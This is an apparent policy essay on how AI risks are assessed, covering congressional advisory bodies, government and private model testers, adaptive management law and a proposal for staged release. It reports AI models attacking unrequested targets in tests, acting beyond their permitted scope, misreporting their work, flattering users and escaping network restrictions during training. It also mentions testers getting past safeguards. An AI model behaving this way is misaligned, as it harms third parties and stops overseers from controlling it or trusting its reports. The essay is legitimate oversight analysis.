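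The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from the Research Service and three from GAO's technology team. The adviser would serve for five years, but either chamber could end the term early by resolution. A House majority that disliked a briefing on AI could therefore remove the adviser without the Senate's agreement. OTA's evenly divided board offered better protection against this kind of dismissal.

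The briefings could also favour industry. The commission's summary says they would include experts from both industry and academia, but the draft text mentions only contributions from "leaders in technology industries", whom members already hear from a great deal. The draft also gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out paragraph (2), on removing the adviser, when it evidently should refer to paragraph (1), on the appointment.

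| | OTA under its existing statute | GAO's unit under the Tech FUTURES Act | Adviser under the Tech CONNECT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | studies of a technology's effects and the policy options | studies, short memoranda, briefings and early warning of new technologies | briefings, answers to questions and help with hiring |
| Who can ask | committee chairs, the board or the director | any member or committee | any member or committee |
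| Control | board split equally between the parties | head of GAO | Speaker and Senate president pro tempore appoint; either chamber can dismiss |
| Annual budget | $6 million requested in 2025 | $13.4 million authorised | no figure |
| Speed | 18 months to two years for a full study | no deadlines, but designed to include short products | briefings every month |

Both drafts still needed sponsors in the House and Senate in July. For AI, the GAO option seems the most practical, because the team already exists and could start on a request immediately. The adviser would help members use the team's reports. An OTA with a bipartisan board would be more likely to survive an unpopular finding, but Congress has declined to fund one for three decades.

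### Commissions and task forces

Congress has found it easier to create temporary bodies than permanent ones. Temporary bodies need no permanent budget, and their leaders can recruit prominent people who would never join a government office but will serve for a year or two. However, these bodies disband just as their members have learned the subject.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The privacy group EPIC had to sue to make it open its records and meetings to the public. Its final report ran to more than 750 pages and dealt mainly with military AI and competition with China. The report recommended impact assessments for AI that intelligence and law enforcement agencies would use on Americans, but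 not for frontier models in general.

Congress put many of the commission's recommendations into its defence laws. This was easier because the commission had drafted legislative text and the defence bill passes every year. The commission also called for public investment in American chipmaking. Congress provided about $52 billion for this in 2022, although many others had lobbied for it too.

The Senate tried a quicker approach in autumn 2023, when Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held nine closed forums with more than 150 guests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. In their May 2024 roadmap, the senators called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, the same figure that Schmidt's commission had proposed. They left most of the rules to existing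 committees, and no major law on AI models followed. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, says in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

The House set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. That December the task force published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, in which it favoured moving in small steps. Little of the report became law. In 2025 Congress passed a measure against non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, but senators had introduced that bill before the task force reported. The task force's clearest effect may have been on its own leaders. Jay Obernolte, the chair, later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, the co-chair, co-wrote the Kill Switch bill.

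California's expert group had much more influence on legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court, led it. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments and published the final report in June. It favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, included the first three but did not make outside evaluation compulsory.

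The California group was better placed than the federal groups to influence legislation, though not necessarily wiser. Its report was for a governor who had asked for advice and could sign a resulting bill, and a state senator had a bill ready to amend. The House task force had no one in a similar position to act on its advice, and it reported only weeks before a new president with different plans took office.

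House Democrats appointed their own party commission in December 2025. Its five members include Lieu and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the commission's members received outsized support from AI-linked donors and political groups, one of which had endorsed Gottheimer. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not determine how a member will act. Gottheimer later introduced the American AI Security Act, one of the strictest proposals in Congress.

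### A special committee

Several senators now want a committee devoted to AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for one on 9 September 2026, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, followed on 24 September. Luján, who had earlier sponsored a bill to revive OTA, argued that task forces and caucuses help members learn but cannot provide sustained oversight (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His letter did not specify who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would cover.

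Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November, during the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, supported a joint committee. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), his plan also included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Schumer won on 1 December and had not said whether he would create a committee.

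The main obstacle is jurisdiction. AI affects defence, energy, finance and employment, and each has a committee whose chair would lose influence. Ted Cruz, the departing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said it made no sense to take the subject away from existing committees. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a select panel. They have a point, because members who have spent years on cybersecurity would have to explain it to a new committee. But at present, a bill on frontier models can get stuck between several committees that each handle part of it.

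A new House group avoids the fight because it has no jurisdiction. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started in November with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. It would draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That could produce answers quickly, but Bartlett's complaint from 1963 would apply to many of those contacts.

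### What these bodies cannot do

OTA's statute lets its board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. With six voting members from each party, a majority of the full board would need votes from both parties. The board could probably obtain a developer's test reports this way. It is much less clear that a subpoena for documents could force a company to let investigators run experiments on an unreleased model, and a court case over the question could last until the model was no longer at the frontier. The adviser in the Tech CONNECT draft could demand information only from federal agencies. The House task force and California's group had to rely on what companies chose to share.

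A chamber could grant a select committee subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) notes that existing committees already have that power and that Democrats will control it from 3 January 2027. Democrats therefore do not need a new committee to demand OpenAI's records of the July attack.

No congressional body can stop a release. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, so even a unanimous committee could not order a developer to withhold a model. Congress could not give GAO the authority to approve models either, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of GAO, may not carry out the laws. Congress would have to give that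 authority to an agency outside its control.

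## Independent public bodies that assess models

CAISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has roughly eight times its budget. Neither has a legal right to see a model or the power to stop a release, so both depend on developers' cooperation. Some bills in Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, while the FRONTIER Act would assign much of the work to licensed private assessors.

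### CAISI and the British institute

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. In August 2026 the administration completed the framework for early access under President Trump's June executive order but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials test for or which results would worry them. The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though it does not list the cases.

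The British institute, which the government set up in 2023, also relies on voluntary access, even though Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only certain American organisations could use the model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in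 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two bodies tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get round its safeguards. The American team got round them in most cases using publicly known methods. The joint report, published in November 2024 about four weeks after the model's release, does not give the exact length of the testing, which it says took place over a limited period with finite resources.

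In a more recent evaluation, the British institute examined what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might do without being asked. It tested the model before release, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from somebody else, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

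These figures do not show how Astra would behave for ordinary customers, because the filters were off. They are more relevant to internal use, since OpenAI had also reduced its models' safeguards before the July attack on Hugging Face. The findings did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra on 3 September, and they were published on 28 September. Two days before the launch, OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, but it is unclear whether the British tests influenced that decision.

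The evaluation also shows why checking an agent's final result is not enough. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake that the agent made along the way. Similarly, a tester who checked only whether Astra had finished its task would have missed the attack.

The Associated Press interviewed Kapoor for a story on CAISI's troubles, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that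 the White House could alter or bury inconvenient findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Bills to give the government's testers a legal basis

Establishing CAISI by statute would make it harder to abolish, but the bills that would do so give it little power. The June substitute text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The centre could test models under voluntary agreements, including in classified evaluations, and its director could choose whether to publish the results. It would close after five years unless Congress extended it.

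The bill would also forbid any government, federal or state, to regulate a company's related activities using information that the company gave the centre. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it could prevent a regulator from acting on the best available evidence of a danger. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the centre's test results, because the centre produces those itself.

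The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which has sponsors from both parties, is an even weaker basis for assessment. Its centre would mainly help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, using information that is public or volunteered by companies.

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. Hospitals, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could test how an unreleased model affected their own systems, which would bring in some of the local knowledge that a public comment process is meant to collect. Any resulting security advice would be voluntary.

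Warner's bill would also create an AI Risk Board at NIST. The board would decide how to measure dangerous abilities, but it would not approve individual models. Five agencies would choose members, and the commerce secretary would appoint outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members would need top secret clearances and would have to disclose their financial ties publicly. They could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers. The bill does not limit the number of outside experts, so a secretary who disliked the board's direction could appoint enough new members to change it.

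### Licensed private assessors

For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea, argues against simply giving CAISI more money in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that a market for verification would attract investment and talent to the problem. The strongest outside testers now depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

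Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants a licence would have to submit a plan explaining its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers correct problems, and what qualifications its staff and subcontractors have. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Regulations would define independence in more detail, with rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

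An IVO would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would also review models used only internally. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. Its reports, due at least every six months, would go to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to have the findings softened first.

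Hadfield compared verification under the earlier Great American AI Act to a crash test of the product itself. The FRONTIER Act defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. An IVO could test models as part of that review and must specify in its plan which benchmarks it would use, but the definition does not expressly require it to run the tests itself.

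An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed seriously from the plan, if it stopped being independent, or if it let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose it if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's risk standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate recommendation. This rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict, which matters because the bill protects it from most lawsuits. But somebody has to discover the failure first, and catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could collect fees for years before anyone had evidence against it.

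The duty to hire an IVO would begin only once the government had licensed one that could take on a client, and most developers would then have a year to comply. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would learn if none had been licensed.

California legislators introduced two bills on private AI assessors in 2025. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury and property damage suits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about them. A register is a fairly weak check because it records who the auditors are without judging their methods. SB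 813's certificates would have given companies a stronger reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also begun to admit evaluators voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, who would work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, these organisations can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the responsible researchers.

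Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Goodfire's analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

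This access could reveal problems that a tester given a finished model would never see, including weaknesses in monitoring like those behind the July attack. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and the subjects. As the Associated Press points out, companies can limit an evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator.

Under a voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. OpenAI says its agreements with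 the four evaluators also support its commitments under the accord, so the accord may not bring in many new assessors.

### Government examiners or private ones

| Assessor | Basis for access | Who chooses it | Who can end its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | voluntary agreements | US government | developer |
| UK institute | voluntary agreements | UK government | developer |
| IVO | FRONTIER Act, if passed | developer, from those with a licence | government, by revoking the licence |
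| Embedded evaluator | agreement with the developer | developer | developer |
| Accord's auditor | voluntary pledge | developer | developer |

Private assessors can probably hire experts more easily, because they can set their own salaries. The House bill for CAISI would let it hire up to 15 specialists and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, which is under $300,000. That is generous for the civil service but much less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. CAISI's present budget would cover only 25 people at a cost of $400,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

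Government testers have the advantage in assessing risks from weapons and foreign hacking, because they can hold clearances and compare a model's answers with classified information. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules do not mention clearances. An IVO without clearances could test whether a model gives detailed advice about a pathogen, but might not know which details a weapons programme lacks.

CAISI's loss of directors shows how exposed a public assessor is to politics. A private assessor, such as an IVO, is more exposed to pressure from its clients. An IVO with five clients that pay equal fees could lose a fifth of its income if it condemns one client's safeguards, because that client might move to a competitor.

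ARI proposes to start with government examiners and add private ones only if a healthy market develops. In the first phase, government staff would do all the examinations. In the second, each developer would also choose an accredited IVO for each type of risk. In the third, two IVOs would examine the developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, which would still do some examinations itself. A large difference between two assessments would prompt a further review. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would limit how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer. It would also rotate examiners and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine.

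Throughout, only the government could decide whether a developer's framework was good enough. ARI would delegate the narrower question of whether the developer had followed it. This division is sensible, and having two examiners makes a lenient one easier to spot. The blueprint does less to limit political control, since it would let the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI, do all the government's work. Requiring the examiners to publish at least a summary of each finding would make it harder for the White House to suppress one.

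### Scientific panels and the questions nobody tests

Two international bodies review evidence about AI without testing models or deciding on releases. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments and does not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 to publish a yearly summary of research on the effects of non-military AI. Both can show officials where researchers agree, but they depend on studies that others have already published, so they would have little information about a model that a company finished last month.

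The panels cover a wider range of effects than most of the assessors do. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses jobs and privacy as well as weapons. IVOs would consider only catastrophic risk, and ARI's list of risks consists of weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The UK institute is a partial exception. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that about a third of the British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. The Senate bill for CAISI mentions employment only to have the centre list occupations that need training in AI.

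OTA would have treated AI's effects on work, education and public life as central subjects and compared policies for dealing with them. Studying these effects requires different skills and much less access to secret information. Schools and employers hold most of the evidence on how AI tutors affect learning and how coding agents affect junior jobs, so a congressional office could study those questions without handling a model's weights.

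## Assessment during development and after release

A forecast made before release starts to go out of date as soon as people use the model. One remedy is for outsiders to work with researchers while they are still building a technology and can easily change it. Another is to treat the decision to release as provisional and revise it by rules set in advance. Social scientists have tried the first approach, mostly in nanotechnology. American land and wildlife agencies have promised for decades to revise their decisions as they learn, and the resulting lawsuits show how such promises fail.

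### Social scientists in the laboratory

OTA and its European counterparts advised legislators and had little contact with the laboratories whose work they assessed. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, found a similar gap in federal research on the ethical and social implications of programmes such as the Human Genome Project, which had little connection with the science itself. They proposed that social scientists join research projects from the start. Their example was nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms, and they suggested four activities:

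- studying how people responded to comparable technologies in the past
- mapping which laboratories are working on what
- following public knowledge and attitudes through surveys and press coverage
- bringing researchers and members of the public together to discuss possible effects

Chemists were then designing tiny crystals with pores that could trap particular pollutants. In principle, releasing the crystals into dirty air could clean it, but people would want to know the effects of breathing them in. Under the proposal, assessors and chemists would write a first scenario, and members of the public would help produce alternatives. The chemists might then change their research questions or choose another application. Everyone would record their thinking in interviews or diaries so the assessors could later check whether the discussions had made any difference.

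None of this requires accurate prediction. Guston and Sarewitz compare it to preparing for hurricanes. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. Guston later directed a centre at Arizona State University that developed the approach as "anticipatory governance", which combines foresight, public engagement and joint work between social and natural scientists.

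The best-known trial took place in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado in Boulder. For about three years in the mid-2000s, Erik Fisher, who came from the humanities, regularly asked the engineers what they were deciding, what else they could do and what might follow. He reported that some of them voluntarily changed their experiments and their handling of safety and waste. But the trial covered only one laboratory, the changes were modest, and Fisher both asked the questions and reported the results.

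AI companies have tried parts of the approach. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. When it released Claude 3 the next year, Anthropic said it had added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI are closer to its researchers than the participants were to Anthropic's, but they mainly look for faults in models and safeguards rather than effects on society.

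The usual objection is that such work seldom has power over decisions. Fisher could ask an engineer about an experiment but could not stop it, and Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to use. The objection applies most to launch dates, which executives set under commercial pressure, and less to the many small choices researchers make, such as which behaviours to test. If somebody had kept asking OpenAI's researchers in early 2025 what would happen if users rewarded agreement, the company might have tested for flattery before it updated GPT-4o. Embedded social scientists are therefore a good source of questions, but a regulator could not rely on them as a check on a company's decisions.

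### What courts required of adaptive management

Adaptive management began as a criticism of environmental impact statements. In a 1978 book, the Canadian ecologist C.S. Holling and his colleagues argued that ecosystems change too unpredictably for an agency to assess a project only once. They proposed a cycle in which a manager sets a goal, predicts how the ecosystem will respond, acts, monitors the result, and revises both the prediction and the action. In more ambitious versions, the action is itself an experiment. For instance, a manager might treat small plots in different ways to find out which treatment keeps invasive plants away.

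Agencies adopted the term "adaptive management" enthusiastically but often left out most of the cycle. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call the usual practice "a/m-lite", which almost always lacks testable hypotheses and sometimes lacks monitoring. One reason was that Congress tended to fund the first plan but not the years of measurement that should follow. Vague plans also let agencies postpone unpopular decisions. At the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming, managers planned to reduce the winter herd from 13,000 to 11,000 and move away from feeding the elk, a practice local people strongly supported. A federal judge upheld the plan even though it promised a "structured framework" of criteria for the change without saying what the criteria were.

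Other judges were stricter. Ruhl and Fischman found 31 federal decisions on whether an agency's use of adaptive management was lawful, and the government lost more than half of them. Some of those losses had causes other than adaptive management, and agencies do fairly badly in natural resource cases generally. The Forest Service, for example, won only 57.6 percent of 729 cases over its land management between 1989 and 2002. The judges' reasons are therefore more useful than the win rate.

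The clearest comparison comes from two plans for the same dams and pumps, which move water through the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta in California. The Endangered Species Act required the agencies to be reasonably certain that the system would not jeopardise protected fish. The plan for a small fish called the delta smelt had an elaborate table of danger signs. If one appeared, a working group had to meet and consider what to do. Judge Oliver Wanger rejected this plan in 2007 because nothing required the group to act. The following year he sent back the plan for salmon and related fish on other grounds, but approved its adaptive part. That plan put binding conditions on the operators, who had to reopen their consultation with the federal fisheries service if the water temperature reached 56 degrees Fahrenheit.

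Judges have also stopped agencies from dropping the monitoring. The Northwest Forest Plan, which covers 24.4 million acres in Washington and Oregon, required surveys for more than 400 species, some of them before logging could start. The Bush administration removed the requirements in 2004, but a court overturned the change because officials had not properly analysed its consequences. When opponents of two timber sales demanded a supplementary impact statement in light of new information, however, judges refused because the plan already had a procedure for dealing with such information. An agency that commits itself to real monitoring can therefore avoid having to write some supplementary statements later.

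A review by the Environmental Defense Fund (2018), an advocacy group, similarly found that courts tended to uphold plans that were specific about monitoring and about the thresholds for particular actions. However, Fischman and Ruhl, in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, describe a mismatch between the flexibility that adaptive management needs and the legal requirements for transparency, public participation and a final decision. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that administrative law should change to accommodate adaptive management.

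In the delta cases, Wanger had a legal standard to apply. The smelt plan was more detailed than most, but it failed because it did not make the required protection of the fish reasonably certain. If an AI statute only required developers to describe how they would monitor their models, a judge would have no comparable standard, and a plan as vague as the one for the elk might well survive. Ruhl and Fischman recommend that Congress require measurable goals, testable hypotheses and exact criteria for judging the results.

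### Iterative deployment against that standard

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems gradually and learning from their use, much as it did with GPT-2 in 2019. In March 2025 it defended the practice in a post that described the path to human-level AI as continuous, with no sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also objected that the post biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The dispute is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Wanger made the agencies show that their plan would protect the fish, whereas on Brundage's reading, OpenAI would leave it to worried people to show that a model was dangerous.

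The court cases suggest asking whether the developer said beforehand what it expected, monitored the results, and set thresholds at which it would have to act, and whether any outsider could enforce those thresholds. The answers differ quite a bit among three episodes at OpenAI.

OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users had posted examples of absurd praise. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI was able to correct the mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and the fault was obvious in a single conversation. But it had not published a forecast about flattery or a threshold for withdrawing the update. Users did much of the monitoring, and OpenAI alone decided to withdraw the update.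 Afterwards it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model working on long tasks without help failed in new ways during limited internal use. The tests before deployment had not captured these failures. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This is much closer to Holling's cycle, since the failures changed both the tests and the way staff used the model. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict all behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the means to pause or roll back a model.

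However, the summary of the episode doesn't give the failure rate that led to the pause or the rate that would lead to another. OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the day it says it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. That attack grew out of evaluations that OpenAI's monitors were not covering. A company can follow the cycle carefully in one part of its work and neglect it in another, and an outsider who could inspect both would be more likely to notice.

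In the third episode, OpenAI acted before release, announcing on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Persistence makes a model more useful but gives it more chances to overstep, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, acknowledged "a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

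This was the best of the three outcomes because no customer had to encounter the problem first, but it is hard for outsiders to learn from. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not say which ones. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had similar faults. In British tests with the usual safeguards off, it sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The testers cautioned that GPT-6 Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation. Without figures for both models, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was much worse or OpenAI had raised its standard.

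In cybersecurity, OpenAI has come closest to a threshold set in advance. Its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence that Astra might reach that level as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until the company moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Like the salmon plan, this tied a named condition to a consequence. But OpenAI wrote the condition and can change it, even under California's law.

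### Where learning by release fails

Adaptive management depends on being able to revise the decision to release a model, which is impossible once a developer has published the model's weights. Offering the model as a service for a few months first helps only partly, because customers use it with filters and monitoring, and their behaviour reveals little about what people would do with a copy that has neither. Before publishing weights, a developer should have testers remove the safeguards and retrain the model, as a determined criminal would.

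A small first stage can also miss a rare harm. Suppose 1,000 people try a model for a month and none comes to serious harm. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 2.4 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would come to serious harm. The estimate also assumes that the trial users resemble everybody else, which they probably would not if they were professionals using the model at work.

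Other harms are slow or hidden. A month is too short to show whether students who rely on a model learn less over a school year. Criminals conceal their activity, and the victim of a fraud rarely knows which model wrote the message. Much of this won't appear in a developer's records, so the monitoring has to include surveys and information from schools, banks and the police. Incident-reporting laws could provide some of this information, but the state laws on frontier models cover only the most serious incidents.

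The approach is weakest when the first failure could be catastrophic. Fish populations often decline over several seasons, which leaves time to change the flow of water, but AI agents can do damage within hours. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An alarm alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. For this kind of risk, the limits have to be in place before the first run, and crossing one should stop the run automatically. Developers can still learn from near misses, such as a blocked attempt to reach the internet. With biological weapons there may be no informative near miss, so releasing a model to see what happens is not an acceptable test.

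### A combined design

A regulator could combine a short forecast with staged release and binding rules for revision. Before a model first runs code, the developer would file a statement of perhaps ten pages. It would set out the main dangers, the alternatives to a general release, and a few forecasts with dates and probabilities. It would also list the measures the developer will track and how the developer will respond to bad results. The developer would add to the statement at each stage instead of trying to predict everything at the start.

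The figures in the table are only examples, but a real plan would need to be equally specific.

| Stage | Needed before it starts | Dated check | Threshold and required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use with tools | an independent reviewer confirms that containment and monitoring work | every week | any unauthorised connection to an outside network stops the run |
| Up to 10,000 users at selected partners | weekly checks passed; tests of misuse completed | after 30 days | if the weapons filter misses more than 2% of a standard set of requests, no new users until the developer repairs it |
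| General access | partner results published | after 90 days, then every six months | if signs of emotional dependence reach twice the forecast level, the developer reopens the assessment and restricts the features responsible |
| Published weights | official approval, after tests with the safeguards removed | before release only | no later action can undo it |

Some measures will cross their thresholds by chance. If a developer tracks ten independent measures and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 40 percent. Reopening the whole assessment every time would exhaust the people working on it. For most measures, a first crossing could halt expansion to new users while somebody repeats the measurement within 14 days, and the assessment would reopen only if the result was confirmed. An alarm indicating an escape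 from containment should stop the run at once, even though some of these alarms will be false.

Reopening an assessment should require specific actions, or it could result in nothing more than a meeting, as with the smelt working group. The developer would have to revise its forecast, compare the alternatives again and justify any continued use. The required restriction would stay in force until the regulator had checked the revision. Removing a measure or loosening a threshold would also reopen the assessment, as the court in effect required for the forest surveys.

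Routine updates within the range anticipated in the statement would need only a log entry. Mehta and colleagues describe a similar document, the Reward Report, in which designers set out what they expect of a system and record each later change. They point out that it does not track performance on standard measures over time, so the log would need to do that as well.

The design also needs an outside body with enough authority and money. The statute should set a standard, such as reasonable certainty that severe risks will stay below a stated level, and let a regulator or court enforce the required actions. The regulator should set minimum thresholds for the most important measures, because a company that chose all its own thresholds could make them too loose to constrain it. Ruhl and Fischman suggest that Congress buy annuities to pay for future monitoring of public land. A developer could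 similarly pay two years of monitoring costs into an independent fund before general release, so that monitoring would continue even if the company lost interest or replaced the model.

Companies will object that they can never treat a decision as final. Businesses made the same complaint about adaptive permits for wetlands, fearing extra costs. Customers who build products on a model also need to know that it will still be available next month. Publishing thresholds in advance gives companies and customers some warning, although it cannot remove the uncertainty. It also makes an unpopular restriction harder for the regulator to put off, because the restriction follows automatically from a published number. The managers of the elk refuge, for example, faced strong local support for winter feeding, and trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.
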